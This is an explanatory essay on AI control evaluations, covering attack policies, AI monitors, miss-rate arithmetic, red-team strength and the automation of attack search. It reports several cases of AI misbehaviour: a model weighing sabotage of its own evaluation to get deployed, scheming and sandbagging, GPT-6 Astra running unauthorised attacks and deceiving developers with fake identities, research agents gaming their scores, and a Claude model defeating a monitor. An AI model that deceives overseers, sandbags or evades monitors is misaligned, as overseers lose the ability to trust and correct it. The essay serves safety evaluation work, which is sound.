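# Using AI to design the attacker in AI control evaluations

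## What a control evaluation is and what the attacker does in it

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold if that system were trying to defeat them. Developers run these tests on AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on a computer by writing code, running commands and using other software. In the test, a model plays a hostile agent. It gets an ordinary job along with a harmful goal, and it tries to reach that goal without setting off the safeguards, while the testers count how often the safeguards catch it. Researchers call this model, together with the instructions or training that make it hostile, an attack policy. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) cites examples from recent Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI system cards, the documents in which developers report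 a new model's abilities and risks.

### Why developers test for hostility

The obvious way to keep an agent from doing deliberate harm is to build one that doesn't want to do any. A model is aligned with its developers if it pursues the objectives they intend, and misaligned if it pursues others. A model can be misaligned without anyone meaning harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended.

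Nobody can yet show that a highly capable model is aligned. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot guarantee their agents will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes don't. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

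Testing how a model behaves does not settle whether it is safe, because models increasingly recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during one evaluation, in which the model considered whether the task was a test of alignment, and then whether to sabotage its own performance in order to get deployed. The worst case of this kind is scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later or unseen. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, compares a scheming model to an insider threat in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), because it appears to help while covertly working against the people it serves. A competent schemer would behave like an honest model on a test of good behaviour, at least if it recognised the test.

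The research group Redwood Research introduced the idea of control. Its *AI Control* defines an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned. A developer can check this without knowing the model's goals, by measuring how well the model could subvert the safeguards if it tried.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, apply a framework from criminal investigation. A model needs means, motive and opportunity to do deliberate harm, so a developer can argue for safety by showing that any one of them is missing. Control evaluations provide evidence about opportunity. They think arguments from opportunity are strongest when developers keep testing the controls adversarially, because controls fail in ways nobody foresaw.

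They do not think control is enough in the long run. They consider safeguards alone a fragile defence against a powerful misaligned model, and they expect evidence about motive to matter most in the end. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether any safety measures can suffice for highly capable systems, and makes the narrower point that the measures needed depend on how capable the system is. A good result therefore applies only to the model that the developer tested, and a stronger successor needs a new test.

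### The parts of the test

A developer might let an agent maintain its cloud computing setup. The agent would have real access, so it could do serious damage as well as useful work. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) gives examples of such damage, including planting a security vulnerability, stealing credentials and sabotaging an experiment.

A monitor, usually another AI model, reviews the agent's actions, and often the reasoning text in which the agent plans them, and flags what looks harmful. A flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains. Some monitors run while the agent is working and can block a step. Others read the full transcript of its work once it has finished, and pass suspicious transcripts to human reviewers. AI monitors, often built from developers' own internal models, are now the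 main way developers oversee the agents they use in-house, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

When one AI model monitors another, the monitor itself may not be safe to rely on, so control researchers sort models into trusted and untrusted. A trusted model is one they judge unlikely to be scheming, usually because it is too weak to scheme well. An untrusted model is capable enough that they cannot rule scheming out, though it may be perfectly well aligned. In Redwood Research's original study, weaker trusted models oversaw stronger untrusted ones, but a weak monitor may not understand what a strong agent is doing. AISI says it is now typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. This reduces the gap in ability, but the monitor's own trustworthiness is harder to establish.

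A control evaluation involves two teams of testers. The defending team, often called the blue team, chooses the safeguards. The red team tries to make them fail, and its main product is the attack policy. A red team can consist of people, AI systems, or both.

The teams work with what Griffin and colleagues call a control task, which has an environment, a main task and a side task. The environment is a purpose-built copy of a workplace, where attacks can actually run without hurting anyone. The main task is an ordinary request from a user. The side task represents the harm the monitor is meant to prevent. In one of their environments, the main task might be to tidy up the configuration of a company's cloud servers, while the side task is to remove the rule requiring staff to confirm logins with a hardware device. In another, the side task is to delete every stored copy of an AI model.

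A single run goes roughly as follows:

1. The attack policy receives both tasks and works in the environment, leaving a transcript.
2. The testers take the instruction to attack out of the transcript, so that the monitor sees only the user's ordinary request and what the agent did.
3. The monitor reads the transcript and either flags it or lets it pass.
4. The testers check whether the side task succeeded.

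After many runs, they compute the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the monitor failed to flag. Griffin and colleagues count only the attacks that worked:

miss rate = successful attacks that the monitor did not flag ÷ all successful attacks

If 200 attacks succeed and the monitor flags 190 of them, the miss rate is 5%. Developers also have to track false alarms on honest work, because a monitor that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero but would be useless to the people reading its flags.

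The miss rate also covers only part of what could go wrong with monitoring. Griffin and colleagues cite a framework from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which divides the assessment into four questions: which agents have a monitor, whether an agent could break the monitor, whether it could hide an attack from the monitor, and whether it could get an attack past the human reviewers even after a flag. The miss rate bears on the third. A monitor with a low miss rate does little good if half the agents run without a monitor, or if a tired reviewer approves an attack that was flagged.

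### Why someone has to play the attacker

A firm can test the security of its offices by hiring people to try to break in. It would learn almost nothing about the locks by watching its staff for a year and seeing no thefts. The testers only play the part of burglars to test the building, and hiring them doesn't imply that the firm suspects its staff. An AI agent already has access, like an employee with a pass and a desk, so in a closer comparison the firm would give its testers the same pass and desk and see what they could carry out past the guards.

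Similarly, if an agent behaves well throughout a test, the monitor has nothing to catch. There are no successful attacks, so the miss rate in the formula above is zero divided by zero. The agent's good behaviour is some evidence about the agent, but not about how the monitor would handle a hostile one.

Before deployment, developers have no real examples of the harm that a new agent might do, as AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) points out. They also can't rely on the model to produce examples in the laboratory, because a model that has passed its alignment tests did not misbehave when testers gave it the chance. Developers therefore generate the examples with an attack policy, which Griffin and colleagues define as a procedure that produces a transcript for a control task, with the aim of completing the side task unflagged. In the simplest case,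 the attack policy is the model that the developer means to deploy, with added instructions to attack. The red team can also train a model to attack. In both cases the monitor faces a stand-in for a real attacker, and if the stand-in attacks clumsily, even a poor monitor will look good.

Researchers disagree about what the attacker in a control evaluation represents. The older view, which follows from Redwood Research's definition, is that we don't know whether the agent is trying to subvert its safeguards. The evaluation therefore assumes that it is and measures how much harm it could do despite them, which gives a cautious upper limit on the danger. Griffin and colleagues took that view in earlier work, but now treat the agent as a fixed object whose future behaviour nobody has seen. They want to estimate the probability that the monitor would miss the transcript containing the agent's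 first dangerous action after deployment. If the aim is an upper limit, the attacker should be as strong as the red team can make it, but a forecast needs an attacker that behaves as the agent really would, which strength alone does not ensure.

### Propensity and misuse

Two other kinds of safety test are easy to confuse with a control evaluation. One measures a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do of its own accord, rather than its capabilities, meaning what it can do when it tries. Bengio and colleagues treat capability and propensity as separate conditions for a loss of control over AI, along with a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. A model can easily have the capability without the propensity.

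*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, September 2026) reports a propensity test in which the testers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing the model did touched a real system. The testers had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt. It carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, in some cases creating fake identities to deceive software developers. This is a finding because nobody had told the model to attack. In a control evaluation, the testers would tell the model to attack and check whether a monitor noticed.

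A propensity test loses its value if the model recognises it and behaves well as a result. This is less of a worry in a control evaluation, because the testers instruct the attacker to misbehave, but they do need its full effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a model with a misaligned goal would probably have an incentive to undermine the evaluation. It could do so by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability, and this would make the monitor look more effective than it is.

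The other neighbouring test concerns misuse, where the adversary is a person. A tester poses as a user and tries to get help with something forbidden, such as a cyberattack, to test the safeguards between users and the model. In a control evaluation, the user makes a harmless request and the agent works against it. Delaney and colleagues' template for risk reports lists resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) under threats from human insiders, and control evaluations under misbehaviour by the AI itself.

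Evidence about misuse sometimes applies to misalignment too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that if a model is too weak at hacking to cause harm when a skilled person uses it, it probably cannot cause harm by hacking on its own either, even if it is misaligned. The developer can then argue for safety without relying on the monitor. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities to be the first to weaken as models improve, and after that the developer has to know whether the monitor works.

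## Why the result depends on the strength of the attacker

A control evaluation measures how a monitor does against the attack policies that a red team managed to build. The developer needs to know how it would do against an agent that picks its own way of attacking, which may be better than anything the red team thought of. A little notation helps to keep the two apart. Let m(a) be the monitor's miss rate against attack policy a. Let A be the set of attack policies open to a real adversary, meaning everything the deployed agent could do with its own abilities and access. The worst case, m*, is the highest miss rate in that set:

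m* = max m(a), over all a in A

Suppose the red team tries one policy from A. Since m* is the highest value in the set,

m(a) ≤ m*

The test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. If the true miss rate against the red team's policy is 2%, then m* is at least 2%, but it could be 3% or 90%. A developer needs an upper bound to argue that a deployment is safe, and the inequality doesn't provide one.

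A weak attacker therefore makes safeguards look good. The monitor stays the same, and m(a) falls because the attack is worse. The attacker may be weak because the model behind it can't do better, because the testers put too little effort into drawing out its abilities, or because it holds back on purpose. The miss rate doesn't show which of these is the cause.

How testers score the attacks can add to this effect. The miss rate leaves out failed attacks, but a LessWrong post, *evaluating red team and blue team capability for ai control*, uses a score that also counts catching a failed attack as a win for the defenders. Suppose the red team launches 100 attacks, 50 of them succeed, and the monitor misses 10 of those 50. The miss rate is 20%. If the monitor also flags 30 of the 50 failures, the defenders have 70 wins and 10 losses, which gives a safety score of 87.5%. A reader could mistake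 that for a miss rate of 12.5%. The post does define safety only for a pairing of attacker and defence, and it rates both sides on a scale like chess Elo ratings. This makes the result less misleading, but a defence's rating against weak attackers is still poor evidence of how it would perform against strong ones.

### More trials do not close the gap

The usual remedy for a doubtful number is more data. Suppose the monitor catches all of 300 successful attacks. If its true miss rate against this policy were p, the chance of 300 catches in a row would be (1 − p)^300, which drops below 5% once p passes about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that m(a) is below about 1%. With 3,000 catches in a row they could say 0.1%. But all of this concerns the one policy they ran. The full error has two parts:

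m* − measured rate = (m* − m(a)) + (m(a) − measured rate)

More trials shrink the second bracket. They do nothing to the first, which depends on which policies the red team tried.

The first bracket can be large. Griffin and colleagues at AISI found in November 2026 that the miss rate of one retired OpenAI monitor rose from at most 0.5% to as much as 23% when only the preparation of the attacks changed. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the low figure ends below 2% and the interval for the high figure starts above 10%. A developer who distrusted the low figure and repeated the same test a thousand times would only have become more confident in it. A more thorough search could find stronger attacks that raise the miss rate above 23%.

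Random testing has the same weakness in other fields. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system looks perfect. An adversary chooses cases deliberately and may go straight to the one that fails. Sampling a few hundred cases can reasonably estimate average performance, but it can't establish the worst case.

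Trying more policies helps, because the highest miss rate among them is a better lower bound than any single one. The red team can do even better by choosing the best policy for each task. Suppose there are ten tasks, one policy always gets through on the first two, and another always gets through on the next two. Each has a miss rate of 20%. An adversary that could tell which policy suits which task would have a miss rate of 40%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that testers of image classifiers do something similar, by running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the red team should rerun the winning policies on fresh trials before it reports a miss rate.

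### What the gap means over a deployment

The difference between 0.5% and 23% grows when an agent can make more than one attempt. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at some harm, each with an independent chance m of getting past the monitor. The monitor catches all ten with probability (1 − m)^10, so it misses at least one with probability 1 − (1 − m)^10. That is about 5% when m is 0.5% and 93% when m is 23%.

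The developer might instead end the deployment at the first detection. The agent then gets a second attempt only if the monitor misses the first, so the chance of at least one miss is m. If the harm requires three undetected attacks, the chance of harm is m³.

| Situation | m = 0.5% | m = 23% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss in ten independent attempts | about 5% | about 93% |
| At least one miss, if the first detection ends the deployment | 0.5% | 23% |
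| Three misses in a row, if the first detection ends the deployment | about 1 in 8 million | about 1.2% |

Stopping at the first detection clearly helps a lot, provided someone acts on the flag, but it doesn't protect a developer who has the wrong value of m. In the last row, the error has grown from a factor of 46 to nearly 100,000.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is probably false. A monitor that always misses one of four kinds of harm and always catches the other three has an average miss rate of 25%, so the formula gives a 94% chance of at least one miss in ten attempts. But an agent that picked one kind of harm at random and tried it ten times would have only a 25% chance of getting through. An agent that knew which kind the monitor missed would get through every time. Real miss rates can be this uneven. In one set of attacks, the monitor that Griffin and colleagues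 tested missed none of the successful attempts at some harmful goals and more than 70% of those at another. An average over tasks can therefore overstate the danger from an agent that chooses at random and understate the danger from one that chooses well.

### Why checking is one-sided

If a red team reports an attack that gets past the monitor, anyone with the test environment can easily check the claim by running the attack and seeing whether the harm occurred and whether the monitor flagged it. They don't need to know how the red team found the attack or trust whoever proposed it. They still have to judge whether the attack is realistic, because an attack can work in the test even if no deployed agent would do it.

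The red team cannot confirm by testing that no better attack exists, because that claim covers every policy in A and nobody can list them all. If ten more attacks fail, the red team has ruled out only those ten. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack defeats it.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that seeing a system fail can show it was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because security is a claim about the future. Herley reports using a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. By Herley's argument, those years don't refute a warning that someone will guess the password, because the break-in may not have happened yet.

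A mathematical proof can cover more cases than anyone could test, and Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available. But the proofs they describe guarantee only that no small change to particular examples will fool the classifier. A proof about a monitor would also need a formal definition of a harmful transcript, which is hard to imagine for harms as varied as sabotage and theft. Herley points out that any proof of security also starts from assumptions about what the attacker can't do.

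A failed search for attacks is some evidence that a monitor is robust. The strength of that evidence depends on how skilled the searchers are and how often similar searches have failed at first and later succeeded. The record so far isn't reassuring. Griffin and colleagues had limited success for several weeks before they found the weaknesses behind their highest figures. If they had run out of time earlier, they could have published a low miss rate in good faith. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*, from July 2026, reports vulnerabilities in every version of an Anthropic monitor that the team tested.

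### The demand for attacks made for the defence

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They let a defender keep a small secret, as long as the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

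Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model go wrong, such as a road sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Researchers kept proposing defences and testing them on existing attacks, and others kept breaking those defences soon afterwards. An attack built against an earlier defence may fail against a new one for reasons that a determined attacker would quickly get around. Researchers therefore began to demand adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines as attacks built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues considered evaluations without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

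By 2020, nearly all newly published defences came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with almost none in 2017, but many of these evaluations were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to get around all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed such evaluations. They found that researchers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

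This can easily happen to honest people. Someone who has spent months building a defence must then try to break it, and an attack that fails because it was applied incorrectly looks just like a success for the defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest some sanity checks. An attack should do better as the attacker's freedom grows, and with enough freedom it should always succeed. It should also succeed against a version of the system with the defence removed. If it doesn't, the attack is broken. A red team can run the same check in a control evaluation by trying its attack policy on a monitor known to be poor. This would expose an attacker that doesn't work at all, but not one that works less well than it could.

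Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences and each attack needed tuning by hand. This was a fair conclusion in 2020, but AISI has since automated part of its search for attacks on monitors, and warns that AI agents may soon outperform human experts at producing them. If they do, a monitor that stops a human red team might still fail to stop a misaligned agent.

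The worst case can also get worse as agents improve. A more capable agent has more policies open to it, so A grows and m* can rise even if the monitor doesn't change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A miss rate measured on last year's agent is therefore less informative about this year's, even if the red team did everything right.

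### Giving the red team an advantage

To get an upper bound, a developer has to argue that the red team's best attack is at least as good as the agent's best. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) makes this an explicit assumption. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, and one based on control evaluations works only if the red team is better at subverting the safeguards than the AI system is. The paper identifies no reliable way to demonstrate this and says it is unclear whether the assumption could hold at all for sufficiently capable systems.

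They did give reasons to find it plausible at the time. A red team can try again when an attack fails, whereas a deployed agent that fails will probably get caught. The red team may also have knowledge and means that the agent lacks, and get help from weaker models that it trusts.

In the notation above, these advantages give the red team a larger set of policies, B, which contains A. The highest miss rate in B can't be lower than m*, so it gives the developer an upper bound on m*, but only if the red team finds the best policy in B or one close to it. The advantages make the argument more plausible, but a red team that searches B poorly may still report a miss rate far below m*, even if its advantages are generous.

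Developers make the same kind of argument about human misuse, where it is easier to defend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes a red team that has at least the resources of the novices it stands in for, including information about the safeguards, and is paid large sums for getting past them. Well-paid experts are very probably better at getting past safeguards than novices. In a control evaluation, however, the adversary is an AI system that may be better at the task than the people testing it.

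### When the attacker is too strong

The inequality m(a) ≤ m* holds only for policies that a real adversary could carry out. If the red team uses a policy from outside A, m(a) can be higher than m*, and the safeguards look worse than they are. Some limit on the attacker is necessary. Carlini and colleagues note that an unconstrained attacker could alter the stored numbers that make up a neural network, which would defeat any defence of the kind they study.

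Control red teams face this problem now. AISI says that its automated search learns from the monitor's feedback in ways that a deployed agent couldn't, and it treats finding attacks that are both strong and realistic as an unsolved problem. The search's ability to try again also supports the argument that the result is an upper bound on the danger. That is useful to a developer who wants a cautious limit, but it distorts a forecast of what the agent will do.

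Researchers who study adversarial examples have had a similar dispute. Many of the standard attacks in their field use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect the model's output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues found that "real attackers don't compute gradients", since they could not identify anyone who did so in practice. If they are right, a defence that fails against gradient attacks may still work against real attackers.

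That argument is weaker for AI agents. Researchers can study what human attackers have done over many years, but developers have no such record for a new agent. The next model may also have advantages that would seem absurd to assume for this year's. Testers can reasonably rule out some powers, such as unlimited practice against the real monitor, if the deployment denies them to the agent, but they have much less basis for ruling out a clever agent.

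Overestimating the attacker does real harm, mostly by making the agent less useful. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 honest tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, which gives the reviewers 50 false alarms. The developer then tightens the monitor until an unrealistically strong attacker fails, which raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, or 500 a day. If the reviewers have time to read only 100 flags properly, they will start to skim and may miss a real attack that the monitor flagged. The stricter monitor can therefore leave the developer less protected against real attackers. Carlini and colleagues say that when attacks are very unlikely and mistakes do little harm, any loss of ordinary performance may be unacceptable. But mistakes can do great harm when an agent is capable of the worst attacks, so developers will reasonably accept some false alarms in those cases.

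Overestimates of an attacker's abilities also tend to last. Herley separates assumptions about what an attacker can't do from assumptions about what an attacker can do. The first successful attack reveals that a designer was wrong to assume attackers lack some ability, but no observation can reveal that a designer was wrong to assume they have it, because the absence of attacks looks like evidence that the safeguard is working. Safeguards therefore accumulate, since new information can justify adding one but can never show that one is unnecessary. Developers of AI agents can limit this accumulation a little, because they can measure the false alarms and delays a safeguard causes even when they can't measure whether they need it.

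I would not treat the two errors as equally bad, and neither should a developer whose agent could do severe harm.

 An overestimate shows up as wasted effort and tired reviewers. An underestimate may stay hidden until an attack succeeds.

Griffin and colleagues point out that giving the red team more advantages makes a high miss rate easier to dismiss as unrealistic, while giving it fewer makes it hard to claim that a low miss rate is a cautious estimate. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by making the attacker as strong as possible. The developer can partly address it by deciding before the test which advantages the attacker will have and what miss rate would change the decision to deploy. It can also help to report several miss rates, each with the advantages behind it, much as Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to plot an attack's success against the freedom they allow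 the attacker. Readers who think the strongest attacker is unrealistic can then see how much the miss rate depends on it.

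## Which parts of the design AI can do and people can check

A red team may need weeks to find a monitor's weaknesses, as Griffin and colleagues did, and a developer that changes its agent or monitor every few months has to repeat that work each time. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, argue that human testers may not keep up, because a person can try only so many ideas, while the number of systems to test and ways they can fail grows as models improve. They want developers to be able to gain more confidence from testing by using more computing power, without waiting for scarce researchers. In a first trial at Anthropic, they told a Claude model to defeat a monitor that screens training data, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

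Extra computing power is most useful when the search finds a real weakness, because the developer can then fix it. A search that stops finding anything new is harder to interpret. Let M(n) be the highest miss rate among the first n attack policies tried in a search, and suppose it climbs to 5% and stays there for a thousand further attempts. The search may have reached the worst case, m*, or it may have stalled at 5% when a better attacker would have reached 60%. Extra computing power justifies more confidence only if the developer can tell these cases apart.

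### Four degrees of assistance

Anyone can rerun a finished attack, but it is harder to know what the designer overlooked, and it gets harder as the model does more of the design.

In the most limited arrangement, the red team writes an attack plan and the model follows it in the test environment. Anyone can then compare the transcript with the plan. If the attack fails, the team can usually tell whether the plan was bad or the model followed it badly. Because the team came up with the ideas itself, it also knows which ones it dropped.

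People can instead supply an idea and have the model develop it. A red team might suspect that a monitor is poor at judging one kind of harm, and ask a model to turn that suspicion into working attacks. A person can still check whether the attacks test the original suspicion, but this gets difficult after fifty rounds of revision, because the version that scores best may have little to do with it. A failure is also harder to interpret, because the suspicion may have been right but the model may have developed it poorly.

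If the model proposes attacks and people select which ones to run, the team can throw out duplicates and reject attacks that no deployed agent could carry out. But people can choose only from what the model proposed, and they have to guess from reading which attacks will work. They may also fail to recognise the merit of an attack they would never have thought of. When running an attack takes little time and compute, it is better to run them all and have people judge whether the successful ones are realistic.

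In the most automated designs, the model runs the whole search, proposing an attack, trying it and using the score to revise it. People set the harmful goal and the scoring beforehand, and afterwards they get the best attacks and logs far too long for anyone to read. Some methods leave even the goal loosely defined. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) distinguishes automated methods that let testers specify the harm directly from those that learn what to look for from examples or a classifier's feedback. Methods of the second kind don't require anyone to write down the goal of the search, so a person checking the results may first have to work out what it was.

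A team can also mix these arrangements within one attack. A 2025 project described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* split sabotage into component skills. With a split like this, people could design some components while a model handles others. Teams have little guidance on how to divide the work. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), existing tools support individual activities, such as generating adversarial examples, but are less helpful for deciding how much AI should do in each part of an audit.

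### Three ways of judging research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can judge the results. In "number go up" research, people try to improve a clear measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text from the internet. In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes biology and most experimental work on AI alignment, people ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data. They often disagree, but further experiments and mathematics settle many of the disputes. In conceptual research, people have no experiments or mathematics to settle disputes, so they can only think and argue, as they do in philosophy. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging such work.

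Work is classified by how people can check it, however much cleverness it took to produce. Carlsmith does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because other physicists could check it against observations and mathematics. An attack might likewise take extraordinary ingenuity to invent but only a few minutes to score, so scoring attacks is number-go-up work. This gives control evaluations an advantage over red teaming in general, which has no standard definition of success, according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025).

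Other parts of attack design are closer to normal science. A red team may want to know whether the monitor missed an attack because of the kind of harm involved or because of a quirk of the test environment. To find out, the team can change the environment, predict the result and run the attack again. The team can also investigate whether a deployed agent would have the access that the attack relies on, since this is largely a matter of fact.

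Judging whether the search for attacks was complete is mostly conceptual, because no experiment before deployment reveals the best attack a capable agent would find. Carlsmith regards a safety case as partly conceptual too, because someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process behind it. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee has deliberately hidden. The review can still be good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee. A red team can judge each attack by examining it, but a list of attacks doesn't show which ones are missing. To judge whether the list is complete, the team needs evidence about how widely the model searched and whether it was really trying.

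In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can give even untrusted AIs tasks where the goal is to raise a metric, because anyone can measure the result. This is true of the attacks a model hands over, but an untrusted model could withhold its best one. frmsaul still expects people to decide which metrics are worth raising, and counts some kinds of adversarial robustness among the problems that are hard to quantify.

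### The automated alignment researchers

Some of the best evidence about fully automated search comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that make other models behave better. This purpose is the opposite of an attacker's, but the procedure is much the same. An agent proposes an idea, tries it, reads the score and proposes another.

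They chose ten alignment failures, among them deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement that it had achieved:

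share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not score well by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried the best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to draw out misbehaviour in another.

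For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected training methods from 28 researchers. Each researcher had published on one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human idea.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of 150 noisy scores is likely to be too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs,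 against an average of 20% for six researchers' proposals, but that the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the measurements, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also don't treat the result as a direct contest between agents and people. They estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers, so even an agent that is mediocre at searching could be worth using.

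Starting from human ideas did not help the agents much. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a researcher's idea to develop and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, they also gave five agents five different human ideas. These agents started with more variety than agents that shared one idea, but lost this advantage within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, nearly all their proposals belonged to one family. A red team that starts a search with varied ideas therefore can't assume the search will keep exploring them.

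The agents mostly settled on techniques already popular in the research literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published approach. Chen and colleagues then repeated the sycophancy search with an AI judge that rejected any proposal it found too predictable. The new search reached a higher score than the original, although its winning method did worse in the Petri tests. Chance may explain part of the difference, since this compares only two searches. Still, the higher score suggests that the original search had levelled off below what the same model could achieve, and a developer cannot tell from a flat M(n) whether this has happened.

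Longer searches levelled off too. In a week-long run on a model with 72 billion parameters, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end and made 112 further submissions without improving on it. Chen and colleagues write that the final score in a similar run on a smaller model was where the search happened to stop, not a demonstrated limit.

An older comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), similarly reports that automated attacks generally did better on challenges that called for systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that called for creativity. Models have improved a lot since, so the human advantage may have shrunk, but the narrow searches in Chen and colleagues' study suggest that it hasn't disappeared.

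The results also depended heavily on what the agents were trying to improve. In one run, Chen and colleagues scored them on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model was worse than before training. An agent that searches for attacks on one monitor could similarly find weaknesses peculiar to that monitor. Knowing them would help a developer about to deploy that monitor, but would be a poor guide to the next version.

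Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. Doing the same in an attack search would inflate the miss rate, unless the red team reran the winning attacks on fresh trials.

### Misleading results without scheming

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated safety research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If people train a model on their own flawed judgements, the model learns to make mistakes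 that they won't notice when they review its work.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that judges overlook. Models also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Copies of one model also share training data and biases, so ten papers by the same model may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Someone who combines them as if they were independent will be overconfident, even if each paper is sound on its own.

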